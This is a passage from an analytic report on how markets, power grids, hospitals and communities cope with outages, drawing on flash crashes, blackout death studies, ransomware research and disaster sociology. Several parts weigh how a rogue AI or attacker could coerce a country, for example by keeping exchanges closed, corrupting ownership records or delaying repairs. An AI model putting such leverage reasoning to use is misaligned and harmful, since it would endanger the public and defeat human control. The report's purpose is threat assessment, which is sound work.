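Share prices moved strangely, but only briefly. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 to above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but undid trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Knight came close to bankruptcy and wrote off another $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position.

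Most of the $460 million Knight lost presumably went to whoever was on the other side of its trades, so the country as a whole lost far less than the firm did.

### Why most of the 2010 damage could be undone

A share price records what somebody last paid. Procter & Gamble's factories and customers were the same at 2:47 as at 2:40, so nothing needed repair once buyers returned. Even the exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and accounted for many of the cancelled trades, calculated their value as usual at the end of the day. Their managers told the SEC that they had noticed nothing unusual inside the funds.

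The exchanges also knew who had sold what to whom, and at what price, so they could reverse a sale by changing the record. Nobody can do this for a spoiled batch of vaccine, a cancer treatment that came too late or a burnt-out pump. When NotPetya stopped Merck's factories, for example, the company could not replace the missing doses by changing its records.

However, cancelling trades also harms some traders. If an exchange cancelled only the first of two trades, someone who had bought a share for $1 and sold it for $30 would have to find another share to deliver. In Knight's case, cancelling every trade would have shifted the loss to people who had traded in good faith, many of them at ordinary prices. Setting the rules in advance therefore helps. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's notice, quotes Schapiro saying after the Knight episode that clear rules on which trades to cancel had given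 the market certainty.

### Circuit breakers since 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The United States already had one for the whole market in 2010, but the Dow's 9.2% fall was too small to trigger it. Later that month, the exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved more than 10% in five minutes, according to the SEC. Such pauses were in force by the time of Knight's error, and Schapiro credited them with limiting the damage.

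South Korea's exchange also has a circuit breaker, which stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls more than 8% from the previous day's close. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reported in June that the main market had already had five of these halts that year, compared with six in all previous years.

The trading halts had mixed results. On March 4, as conflict in the Middle East frightened investors, the exchange halted trading at about 11:17 a.m., but people kept selling afterwards. The index closed down 12.06%, its steepest fall in about 25 years, according to The Financial News (2026). Five days later it fell nearly 9%, which triggered another halt, then recovered to close down 5.96%, The Financial News reported.

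On November 6, the index passed the limit three minutes after the market opened, following a large fall in American technology shares. This triggered the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to the Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the exchange also restricted automated selling shortly after trading resumed.

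Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so these cases don't show how much the halts helped. They do suggest that a pause helps most when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly absent. A pause can do little when a war is driving prices down, or when investors still want to sell after 20 minutes to reconsider.

### A crash with no halts

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges that mostly lack circuit breakers. On the evening of October 10, 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and prices fell sharply. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets. When a borrower's losses come close to the value of the security they put up, the exchange automatically closes the bet, often by selling. This lowers the price further and forces the exchange to close other borrowers' bets.

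Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* found that exchanges closed $6.93 billion of these positions in 40 minutes, 70% of the $9.89 billion closed by early the next morning. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, on the law-firm blog SKrypto, puts the total at about $19.3 billion across at least 1.6 million accounts. Both totals are rough guides to the harm, because a position includes borrowed money as well as the trader's own.

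Some exchanges also closed winning bets, which they do when the losers can't pay. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* points out that a trader who holds such a bet as protection can lose it when it is most needed.

Two days later, bitcoin had recovered to about $112,000, roughly 9% below its high on the day of the crash. insights4vc, in *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, noted that no major lender or exchange had collapsed. Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, went further, judging that the market had broadly withstood the crash, though Wright works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues. Traders whose positions an exchange had closed near the bottom did not benefit from the rebound. No authority could stop every exchange at once or cancel the worst trades on all of them. CoinGecko, a crypto data company, found the largest exchanges still blaming one another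 nearly four months later.

The comparison with 2010 is an imperfect test of circuit breakers because the tariff was real news and would have lowered prices on a market with halts too. Even in this crash, the harm fell mostly on people who had chosen to bet with borrowed money, and it stopped spreading within days.

### AI traders that act alike

The newer worry is that many firms will hand their trading to similar AI systems, which might all sell at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and so amplify a shock. That October, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank did not yet see any systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

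The committee sounded more concerned by the spring. It said that risks from AI in the financial system were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank was simulating how AI traders might herd together and deepen a sell-off.

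Herding would be a financial version of the CrowdStrike failure and could make crashes deeper and more frequent. A trading halt would still stop the selling, but if every firm's model produced the same signal to sell during the pause, selling would resume when the market reopened. This would endanger the economy even if no AI intended harm.

### Can an attacker sustain a threat to markets?

A rogue AI that threatened to crash a market would need to be able to do it repeatedly. But if the exchange halts trading within seconds and cancels the worst trades, each crash does little lasting harm, and the AI's targets have little reason to concede anything to prevent the next one.

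An attacker would do better to make an exchange's operators afraid to reopen it. If they could not trust their systems, they might keep the exchange closed, much as the FAA grounded flights, and the harm would grow with each day of closure.

Closing a stock exchange probably does modest harm for the first few days, because exchanges already close every night and weekend, and wages and card payments don't pass through them. South Korea's ten trading halts in 2026, at 20 minutes each, totaled three hours and 20 minutes.

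A closure of several weeks would be much worse. Savers could not sell investments to pay for a house or an operation, and companies could not raise money by selling new shares. Lenders who hold shares as security would no longer know what those shares were worth. People would trade privately at worse prices. If the closure also covered government bonds, which banks and governments rely on to borrow, the trouble could spread to the banks and disrupt everyday payments. The size of these losses is very uncertain and would depend heavily on which markets shut at the same time.

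Even then, the authorities could reopen without the attacker's permission, perhaps with slower trading and fewer automated orders. The New York Stock Exchange had a manual auction to fall back on in 2010. The attacker would have much more leverage if nobody could trust the records of who owned what. Exchanges could not tell which trades to cancel, and the market might have to stay closed until people had rebuilt the records.

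## How long before an outage costs lives?

A power cut can kill people within hours, whereas closing a stock exchange mostly costs them money. Power cuts are the most useful outages for studying how harm grows, because researchers have estimated the deaths from several of them.

An outage first endangers people with the smallest reserves, such as someone whose breathing machine has a one-hour battery. Others can manage for days on stored food, bottled water and generator fuel. The table gives a rough timeline for a large blackout.

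| Time without power | Main harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Home medical devices, lifts and some water pumps stop; people burn fuel or candles indoors | Emergency records and official death counts |
| One to three days | More deaths from illness, especially among old and frail people | Estimates of excess deaths |
| Several days to a few weeks, in one region | Missed dialysis, carbon monoxide poisoning, deaths in nursing homes | Studies after hurricanes |
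| More than a week, nationwide | Shortages of water, food, fuel and medicine | Projections |

### The first hours

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, cutting off all 25,638 megawatts that Spain was using and all 5,900 in Portugal.

*28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) is the final report of a panel of 49 experts, published by the association of European grid operators. The panel blamed many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that disconnected or cut their output quickly. According to the panel, this was the first blackout on the continental European grid in which generators disconnected one after another while the voltage rose.

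Restarting the grid took much longer. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers began with a few that could start without it, used them to power small "islands", and joined the islands together. Spain had eight islands by 3:30 p.m., Power Peak Digest reports, although some early attempts failed and several lines kept disconnecting. The high-voltage grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. in Portugal and 4 a.m. in Spain, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

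In the 2025 Iberian blackout, homes were without power for anywhere from a few hours to most of a day. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had power again by about 5 p.m., while the last Spanish customers waited until 11 the next morning (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*).

New York's blackout of August 2003 shows that people in tall buildings are among the first to get into trouble. The power failed at about 4:10 p.m. on a day when temperatures were above 90°F, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how lifts and refrigerators stopped, along with the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings with more than six floors. Rescuers freed people from lifts about 800 times. Without those pumps,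 people on the tenth floor can have no water even when the city's reservoirs hold plenty.

Some people also lost the use of machines that helped them breathe. Prezant, Clair and colleagues found in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout* that emergency calls across New York City and admissions at one medical centre rose significantly for breathing and heart problems, which they attribute to failed respiratory devices. The NYC Health Department estimates that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, rising to nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods.

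People can also hurt themselves while trying to cope with an outage. Konstantinoudis and Riou note that four of the eight deaths officially linked to the Iberian blackout came from causes such as generator fumes and household fires.

### How many people died?

An official count includes only deaths that somebody has linked to the blackout. It will probably include a man poisoned by generator fumes, but it may miss a woman whose heart fails after she climbs 12 flights of stairs. Researchers therefore also estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the blackout. This estimate includes indirect deaths, but it doesn't show which people died because of the blackout, and its accuracy depends on how well researchers predict the expected number of deaths.

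Anderson and Bell (2012) used data for 1987 to 2005 to predict how many people would normally have died in New York, allowing for the weather, the season and long-term trends. They estimated about 90 excess deaths during the blackout of August 14 and 15. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28 to 287%) and deaths from illness by 25% (12 to 41%). Because far more people die of illness than of accidents on an ordinary day, illness probably accounted for most of the 90.

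Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August after the blackout. If some of these people would have died within a few days anyway, deaths should have dipped below normal soon after the blackout.

The deaths in Spain are harder to interpret. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained three statistical models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 in 22 Spanish and Portuguese regions, home to about 55 million people. They used the best model to predict deaths for the week of the blackout. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300), whereas the official Spanish count was seven.

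Most of the excess deaths came after the power returned. Delays in reporting deaths could explain this, or people may have died later from missed care. Over the full week, the estimate falls to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died only a few days early. But a longer window also includes more ordinary variation, so the weekly figure is compatible both with no lasting excess and with all 167 deaths being additional.

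In an earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's routine monitoring system and estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval of −35 to 330. This only weakly confirms the later estimate because both teams studied the same deaths. They also disagree about which group had the clearest rise in deaths. The first team found it among people aged 65 to 84, and the second among women aged 85 and over.

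Such findings about particular groups need caution. Konstantinoudis and Riou report 72 estimates, covering two countries, three time windows and various combinations of age and sex. Three or four of the 72 might have 95% intervals that exclude zero by chance, and six did. One of the six showed fewer deaths than expected among Portuguese people aged 85 and over on the day of the blackout, which is unlikely to be an effect of the power cut. The total for Spain is more trustworthy than the subgroup estimates because they聽had chosen the time windows in advance.

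They found no clear excess in deaths in Portugal overall. The estimate for the first three days was six excess deaths, with an interval of −65 to 73. Portugal regained power sooner than Spain and has a more centralised long-term care system, but its much smaller population also makes a small rise harder to detect.

New York lost about 11 people per million and Spain about four. The New York outage was longer and came during hot weather, whereas Spain's came on a mild spring day. Many New Yorkers also live in tall buildings. Death tolls from other outages vary just as much. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a rise in deaths of 2 to 6% after smaller power cuts in New York and about 11% after a typhoon cut Tokyo's power in 2019. Yet *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, also about the Tokyo area, found little effect on deaths.

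A day-long blackout probably kills between a few people and a few dozen per million. This is a serious loss, but hardly enough to threaten a country's survival. An attacker may also struggle to use these deaths as leverage, since nobody in Spain knew about most of the excess deaths from its blackout until long after power returned.

### When hospitals lose their computers

Most digital attacks do not cut off electricity. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied what happens to patients when ransomware disables a hospital's computer systems. They used claims data from Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Their own database lists 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021, 74 of which affected hospitals.

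The researchers followed patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because the attack could not have influenced whether they came. Hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere, so the patients who arrive during an attack may be healthier or sicker than usual, and comparing them with earlier arrivals would be misleading.

This creates another problem, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day, and they tend to be sicker. To correct for this, the researchers measured how much more likely patients in hospital were to die than patients who had recently left, and compared that gap at attacked hospitals with the gap at two other groups of hospitals. One group was similar hospitals in the same state but a different area, and the other was hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

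In their appendix, Neprash and colleagues estimate that the chance of dying in hospital rose by 1.27 percentage points with the first group and 1.40 with the second. Their standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4 to 2.1 and 0.5 to 2.3. The average death rate in the data was about 3.7%, so these estimates match the 34 to 38% increase reported in the published abstract and quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

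That percentage probably overstates the increase in risk, because patients who are still in hospital on the day of an attack already have a higher risk than the average patient. In the comparison hospitals, their death rate was two to three percentage points higher before the researchers adjusted for how ill they were. The increase would be about a fifth to a quarter of their own risk, which is roughly 6%.

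Earlier results were also less clear. In a working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared attacked hospitals with a broader set of hospitals in the same state and found a rise of only 0.77 points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rise was 1.2 points when they used the future victims as the comparison. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, where hospitals had diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care, it was 1.28 to 1.87 points. Worse disruption would plausibly cause more deaths, so this pattern makes the main result more believable.

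The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Perhaps some patients who died during an attack would have died within weeks anyway, or the effect may be too small to detect among a month of other deaths.

SecureWorld (2024) reported an estimate that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* traces these figures to an earlier version of the research. They fit a rise in the death rate of 0.77 to 1.2 percentage points among about 5,500 patients. If the number of patients has not changed, the larger published effects would imply about 70 to 77 deaths, or roughly one per attack. The true total is higher, since the data exclude younger patients, the privately insured, and older people in private Medicare plans. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023)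 that dying in hospital was "still a really unlikely event", though an attack made it more likely.

Nearby hospitals probably prevented many deaths. In the first week of an attack, the affected hospital treated 17 to 25% fewer patients, and its Medicare income from outpatient scans fell by about 44%. Other hospitals in the area took in nearly all the emergency patients it would otherwise have received, without a detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. Affected hospitals were treating their usual number of patients again within three weeks.

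An attack on every hospital in a region would remove this buffer. The CrowdStrike failure disrupted hundreds of hospitals at once, but most of the affected services were back within hours. Nobody knows how many patients would die if every hospital in a region lost its computers for three weeks. Multiplying the deaths from an attack on one hospital by the number of hospitals would probably underestimate the total.

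### Beyond the first few days

Evidence about longer power cuts comes mainly from storms. Superstorm Sandy cut power to more than two million New Yorkers in 2012, and many went without electricity, water and heat for a long time. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* links the storm to missed dialysis, emergency visits for kidney and breathing problems, and carbon monoxide poisoning. But flooding and damaged homes can cause similar harm, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm the power cut caused.

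Florida's nursing homes offer a better comparison, because Hurricane Irma cut power to some of them but not others. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that residents of homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within seven days, and about 10% more likely to die within 30 days, than residents of homes that kept it.

These estimates suggest that extra deaths continued to accumulate after the first week, even though the percentage increase was smaller at 30 days. If residents normally die at a steady rate, a 25% increase over seven days equals 1.75 days' worth of normal deaths, while a 10% increase over 30 days equals three days' worth. The smaller percentage therefore does not show that the people who died early would soon have died anyway. The uncertainty is considerable, since the plausible increase at 30 days ranges from about 2% to 23%.

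These homes were also in a country where most people still had electricity, so utilities could bring in crews, and fuel and medicine could come from elsewhere. In a nationwide blackout, much of that help would be missing.

Only projections exist for this situation. In 2011 TAB, the German parliament's office of technology assessment, concluded that a prolonged and widespread blackout would affect every part of the country's infrastructure, and that it would then be "nearly impossible to prevent a collapse of all of society". According to the publisher's summary on Litnity, essential goods and services could no longer reach everyone in the area after only a few days.

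*What happens during a blackout*, a German book by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, reasons through how each sector would fail. This approach is useful for finding problems that a short blackout wouldn't reveal, but it is much less reliable for predicting collapse, which depends on how people would respond after several days without power. The book notes that recent power cuts in Europe and North America had lasted a week at most and affected only limited areas. They had caused serious disruption and billions of euros in damage, but they could not show what happens in a third or fourth week. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, still calls the book the most comprehensive analysis its author had found.

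The US federal advisory council's 2018 study of long power cuts was also a projection, though a more cautious one than TAB's.

### Would most Americans die within a year?

American debates about grid security sometimes include the much stronger claim that most of the population would die within a year of losing the grid. In a country of about 340 million people, that would mean more than 170 million deaths, or an average of about 466,000 a day.

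New York's 90 excess deaths over two days scale to about 1,900 a day nationwide. For the claim to hold, the daily toll would have to average about 240 times that rate. The toll would certainly rise as a blackout went on, and thirst, disease and hunger could kill far more people than the failure of medical devices. Modern cities also can't feed themselves, so the claim isn't physically absurd.

But it assumes that utilities would restore almost nothing for months, even for water pumps and food warehouses. It also assumes that other countries would send too little help or be unable to deliver it, and that few people could move to places with more food and water. Ukraine has kept functioning through years of Russian strikes on its grid, partly because engineers keep restoring some of the power. Even a few hours of electricity a day can pump water, charge batteries and keep a food shop's refrigerators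 cold.

No blackout has come close to testing the claim, so it is better read as describing what could happen if nearly all repair and relief failed. An attacker able to cause a blackout would not necessarily be able to prevent repair and relief for a year.

### Buffers against repair time

How much harm an outage does depends largely on whether the repair comes before the buffers run out. Suppose a service has a buffer that lasts B days, and that restoring its usual supply takes R days. As a simplification, assume that harm begins only when the buffer is empty. Then

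days of harm = R − B if R is greater than B, and zero otherwise.

A clinic with four days of generator fuel would suffer no harm in a three-day blackout. A five-day blackout would cause one day of harm, and an eight-day blackout, though only 60% longer, would cause four. An attacker might therefore gain much more leverage by delaying repairs for a few days than by causing a much wider outage that lasted a single day.

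Most services need several supplies at once. The clinic can work normally only until the first of them runs out, and it can't return to normal until all of them are back. Suppose it also has enough water for two days, and power returns after three days but water only after six. The clinic would then have four days of harm, from the end of day two to the end of day six, however much fuel it had stored, even though the power cut alone would have caused none.

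Buffers also depend on one another. A generator can run for weeks if fuel trucks keep coming, but the depot needs electricity to pump the fuel, the driver needs a working phone to get directions, and the supplier needs a way to be paid. Anyone estimating how long a hospital can last should state whether they assume deliveries will continue. A plan that is sensible for one hospital can fail if every hospital needs the same few trucks in the same week.

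Service usually returns before most people's lives are at risk. Spain and Portugal had power back within a day, before most people could have run out of food, and hospitals hit by cyberattacks could send patients elsewhere. The people who died were often those who could not last long without power or care, such as the very old, the very ill and people who depended on medical machines.

To gain leverage over a whole country, an attacker would probably have to keep essential services down for longer than any of these outages lasted. The government would have to decide how to respond without good evidence of how much harm the outage would do or how long repairs would take. It might give in to an attacker that could not keep the power off for more than a day, because it believed society would collapse within days. It might also refuse on the basis of Spain's experience, and then discover that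 the second week was far worse than the first.

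## How do people keep going when their systems fail?

How long a country can withstand an outage depends partly on how its people behave. Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, and most of their findings are reassuring.

### What people do in disasters

In 1963 the sociologists Enrico Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and J. Eugene Haas founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University. Over the following decades its researchers interviewed survivors and officials after hundreds of floods, earthquakes, explosions and other emergencies. They found that people seldom panicked. Most looked after their families and neighbours, and ordinary people at the scene did much of the early rescue work.

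Quarantelli used the word panic only when people flee in fear without thinking of others or the consequences. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he argued that people panic when they believe they are about to be trapped, feel powerless and think nobody will help them. A crowd in a burning nightclub with one exit might feel all of this, but people who can't use their bank cards for a week probably wouldn't.

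*Organized Behavior in Disaster* (Dynes, 1970) describes how organisations change when disaster strikes. A fire brigade may do its usual work with its usual staff, while a construction firm may keep its crews and managers but have them dig through rubble. Other groups form on the spot. On September 11, 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats took several hundred thousand people off Lower Manhattan in an evacuation nobody had planned. *American Dunkirk* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2016) found that some crews had started before the Coast Guard called for help.

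Most of the early fieldwork took place in the United States, after sudden disasters that left the rest of the country able to help. Looting is usually rare in such cases, but Quarantelli studied an exception, the Caribbean island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. New York had little trouble in its blackouts of 1965 and 2003, but looters and rioters damaged about 1,600 shops during the blackout of July 1977, when the city was in a financial crisis and unemployment was high. Behaviour in an outage therefore seems to depend a good deal on the state of society beforehand.

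People may also cooperate less when there is someone to blame. The sociologist William Freudenburg used the term "corrosive communities" for places where contamination or an industrial accident had led to years of suspicion and lawsuits. A cyberattack has a culprit, and often a careless supplier too, so it may be more like these cases than like a flood. Even sensible people can use up a shared supply, as drivers did when they queued for fuel after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

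Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that leaders who fear public panic may react badly themselves, for example by withholding information. An attacker could gain leverage from that fear even if the public would have coped.

### What replaced the lost systems

| Case | What stopped | What people used instead | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1970 | Most banking | Cheques that the banks could not process | Six and a half months |
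| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control of part of the power grid | Crews switching equipment by hand | Up to six hours without power, then over two months of manual work |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Computers across an aluminium company | Paper and manual control | Several weeks |
| South Korea, 2025 | 709 government systems | Counters, paper forms and phone calls | Days to about three months |
| France, October 2026 | Refrigeration in about 700 supermarkets | New deliveries | About two days |
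| Iran, 2026 | Access to the global internet | A national network | 86 days |

Ireland's main banks closed on May 1, 1970, in a dispute with their staff, and stayed shut until November 17. Customers could not withdraw money from their accounts or find out whether a cheque was good, but they kept writing cheques. A shopkeeper who took one might use it to pay a supplier, who could pass it on again.

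The economist Antoin Murphy studied the closure in *Money in an Economy without Banks* (1978) and found little sign that economic activity had fallen. He gave much of the credit to the owners of Ireland's shops and its roughly 11,000 pubs (about one for every 270 people), who knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques to accept.

The Irish bank closure was easier to cope with than a cyberattack would be. An earlier closure in 1966 had given people some practice, cash kept circulating, and a few smaller banks stayed open. The main banks' records were also intact, so people expected cheques to clear eventually. If an attacker had destroyed the records, people would not have had that reason to accept a cheque. Even with intact records, the banks took until about February 1971 to work through the backlog.

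Ukraine's fallback to manual operation was much faster. On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The attack had also damaged the companies' control systems, and more than two months later *WIRED* reported that staff still had to operate some equipment manually. It added that American utilities might recover more slowly, because many had less manual control to fall back on.

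The incident tracker DysruptionHub (2026) reports that an attack in July 2026 disabled remote monitoring of a Michigan township's water and sewers, but both services continued safely while the operator restored the connections site by site. Nine Michigan water systems reported similar activity at about that time, and all kept operating safely. The wider wave of attacks caused some operational disruption in other states.

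On March 19, 2019, ransomware hit the computers of Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Its smelters continued at close to normal output with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into parts ran at about half its normal output in the first days and at 70 to 80% after a week, except for its building-products unit, which had almost stopped. According to the BBC, retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. The company recovered without paying a ransom, but the attack cost it about £45 million, by the BBC's count, and delayed its quarterly accounts by more than a month.

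South Korea's government had more trouble, because it lost records as well as services. A battery fire at a data centre in Daejeon on September 26, 2025 led to the shutdown of 709 systems. Post offices lost some electronic services, public offices took paper applications, and bereaved families had to phone crematoria to book funerals. The government posted notices on the private platforms Naver and Kakao. After two weeks, fewer than a third of the systems were working again.

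The fire also destroyed a shared drive that held about 858 terabytes of officials' working files and had no backup elsewhere. Staff could take applications on paper, but they had to reconstruct what they could of the missing files from emails, printed documents and copies on their own computers.

### Supermarkets and blood banks

The French attack of October 12, 2026 destroyed stock within hours. The Associated Press's *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026) reports that attackers raised temperatures in shops' refrigerators to as much as 50°C for about six hours. The supermarket chain Intermarché lost "tens of millions of euros" in a day. At one of its Paris branches, a 4 a.m. alert to a supplier saved most of the fresh fruit and vegetables, but the frozen food had warmed to nearly 40°C.

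Shops were restocking two days after a cyberattack hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. The finance minister said it had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets and saw no risk to the food supply. In the chain Coopérative U, the attack reached 80 of 2,000 shops, and most of those kept their refrigeration running, according to Associated Press' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (2026). Because most supermarkets were unaffected, shoppers could go elsewhere and suppliers could replace the spoiled food.

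A second wave of cyberattacks followed three weeks later in France and several other European countries. Associated Press' *Une banque de sang française touchée par une cyberattaque* (2026) puts the losses at several tonnes of food, worth several million euros. In Athens, a technician needed about two hours to regain control of a butcher's refrigerator, and the owner said the meat was unharmed (James, 2026, *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*).

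This second wave, on November 2, also reached three sites of the French blood service. The service, EFS (2026), said that alarms quickly alerted staff, who either regained control of the cold rooms or moved the plasma elsewhere. No blood products were lost. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *French Blood Banks Hit Alongside Cyberattack On European Supermarkets* (2026), that staff were on duty around the clock and moved the blood to refrigerators "that were not connected".

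The blood service needed both the spare refrigerators and people awake to use them. A supermarket with an equally good alarm might still lose its frozen food if nobody could get there before it thawed.

### Eighty-six days without the global internet

Iran's government cut most people off from the global internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began during mass protests in January, and the second began as the United States and Israel attacked the country on February 28. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the second shutdown from March 1 to May 26, or 86 days. Others date its start to February 28, when traffic first dropped sharply. According to Cloudflare (2026), an internet company that measures traffic, traffic then fell to well under 1% of its previous level. On the day access began to return, traffic peaked at only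 40% of the year's high.

Iranians kept more services than these figures suggest, because the government had built a national network that works without a connection to the outside world. FilterWatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), which covers the first week, lists domestic search engines, maps, messaging apps and government websites among the services that stayed available. Calls within the country were unstable in the first hours but recovered somewhat, and domestic text messaging came back. Callers abroad could not reach people in Iran. The authorities also told people to get news at their local mosque or on FM radio if the networks failed completely.

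Iran's government seems to have managed the second shutdown better than the first, in January 2026. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* notes that the authorities at first cut the national network and landlines too. *From War to Sovereignty*, by the outage-monitoring project IODA, calls the January response "rushed".

Businesses that depended on foreign platforms suffered badly. Online businesses lost between 50 and 90% of their revenue, by one estimate quoted by the German broadcaster DW. About 10 million people had jobs that depended on the internet, and families struggled to reach relatives abroad during a war, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Many people also distrusted the domestic messaging apps because they feared that the security services could read their messages.

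A black market replaced some of the lost access. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran. Sellers of special connections to the open internet charged 40 to 50 times the earlier price per gigabyte. Satellite internet kits that cost about $550 in neighbouring countries sold for up to $2,000. Some companies and researchers could get restricted access through official channels, but layoffs had begun in software, marketing and finance.

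Estimates of the total cost are rough. Independent Persian cites $3.287 billion in direct losses over 88 days, a figure from the monitoring group NetBlocks. This is NetBlocks' estimate of $37.35 million a day multiplied by 88, so it assumes that daily losses stayed constant. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion* (2026) gives an industry estimate of $1.66 to $3.88 billion over about 70 days, or roughly $24 to $55 million a day. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost at $30 to $40 million a day and thought that indirect losses were probably twice as large, which would make the full cost about $1 to $1.30 per person per day in a country of 90 million. War, inflation and an American blockade of Iran's ports were also hurting the economy, so it is hard to separate the effect of the shutdown.

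Iran's government imposed this loss on its own people for nearly three months, so it seems unlikely to make a large concession to an outsider to end a similar outage after a week. But senior officials kept their access to the global internet throughout, and a coercer might cut that off too, or disable the national network that everyone else relied on.

### Why improvisation works, and why it runs down

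People cope best when they have spare staff, space or supplies. Efficient organisations tend to cut these because they look like waste. Dutch supermarkets, for example, take several deliveries a day and keep little in reserve. Pieter Zwaan of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch research body, told Associated Press that shops could not order and deliver so often without computers and electricity. In October 2026 the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize shut down some systems as a precaution after a security incident. The shutdown stopped home deliveries in the Netherlands and left gaps on some shelves.

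Skill and trust matter as much as spare equipment. Ukrainian crews knew how to switch power by hand, and Irish publicans knew their customers well enough to accept their cheques. Neither skill nor trust is easy to buy during an emergency. An engineer from another region could learn the layout of a substation in time, but someone who had just moved to an Irish village would have had trouble getting anyone to take a cheque.

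Improvised work also gets harder to sustain. Staff can work double shifts for a few days, but after the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, hospitals went without many of their systems for weeks. Tired people make mistakes, and no software checks a handwritten record for a wrong dose or a missing digit. Afterwards, someone has to enter all the paper records into the computers on top of the normal work.

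Suppose a fallback handles a share f of the normal work for D days, while the rest waits. Once the usual system is back, it can do its normal work plus a share s of extra work each day. Then

days to clear the backlog = (1 − f) × D / s.

An office that managed 60% of its work on paper for 10 days would have four days' work waiting. If it could then do 10% more work than usual each day, it would need 40 days to catch up. A fallback that handled 80% of the work would cut this to 20 days. So even a short outage can cause weeks of delays, and giving in to the attacker on day 10 would not remove the backlog.

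The formula assumes that work can wait, which is true of a tax form but not of an emergency operation. Hospitals therefore use their remaining capacity for urgent patients and postpone the rest. Postponing routine care limits the early harm, but some of the postponed patients will become urgent if the outage goes on.

Most of these fallbacks also relied on other things that still worked. Norsk Hydro could call in retired workers because other companies were not trying to hire them that week. French supermarkets restocked from suppliers that were still operating. Maersk's staff needed working ships and ports to handle cargo by hand after NotPetya. An attack on all of a country's large companies at once would remove much of this help, so one company's experience is a poor guide to how a whole country would manage, especially after the first few days.

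### Are fallbacks disappearing?

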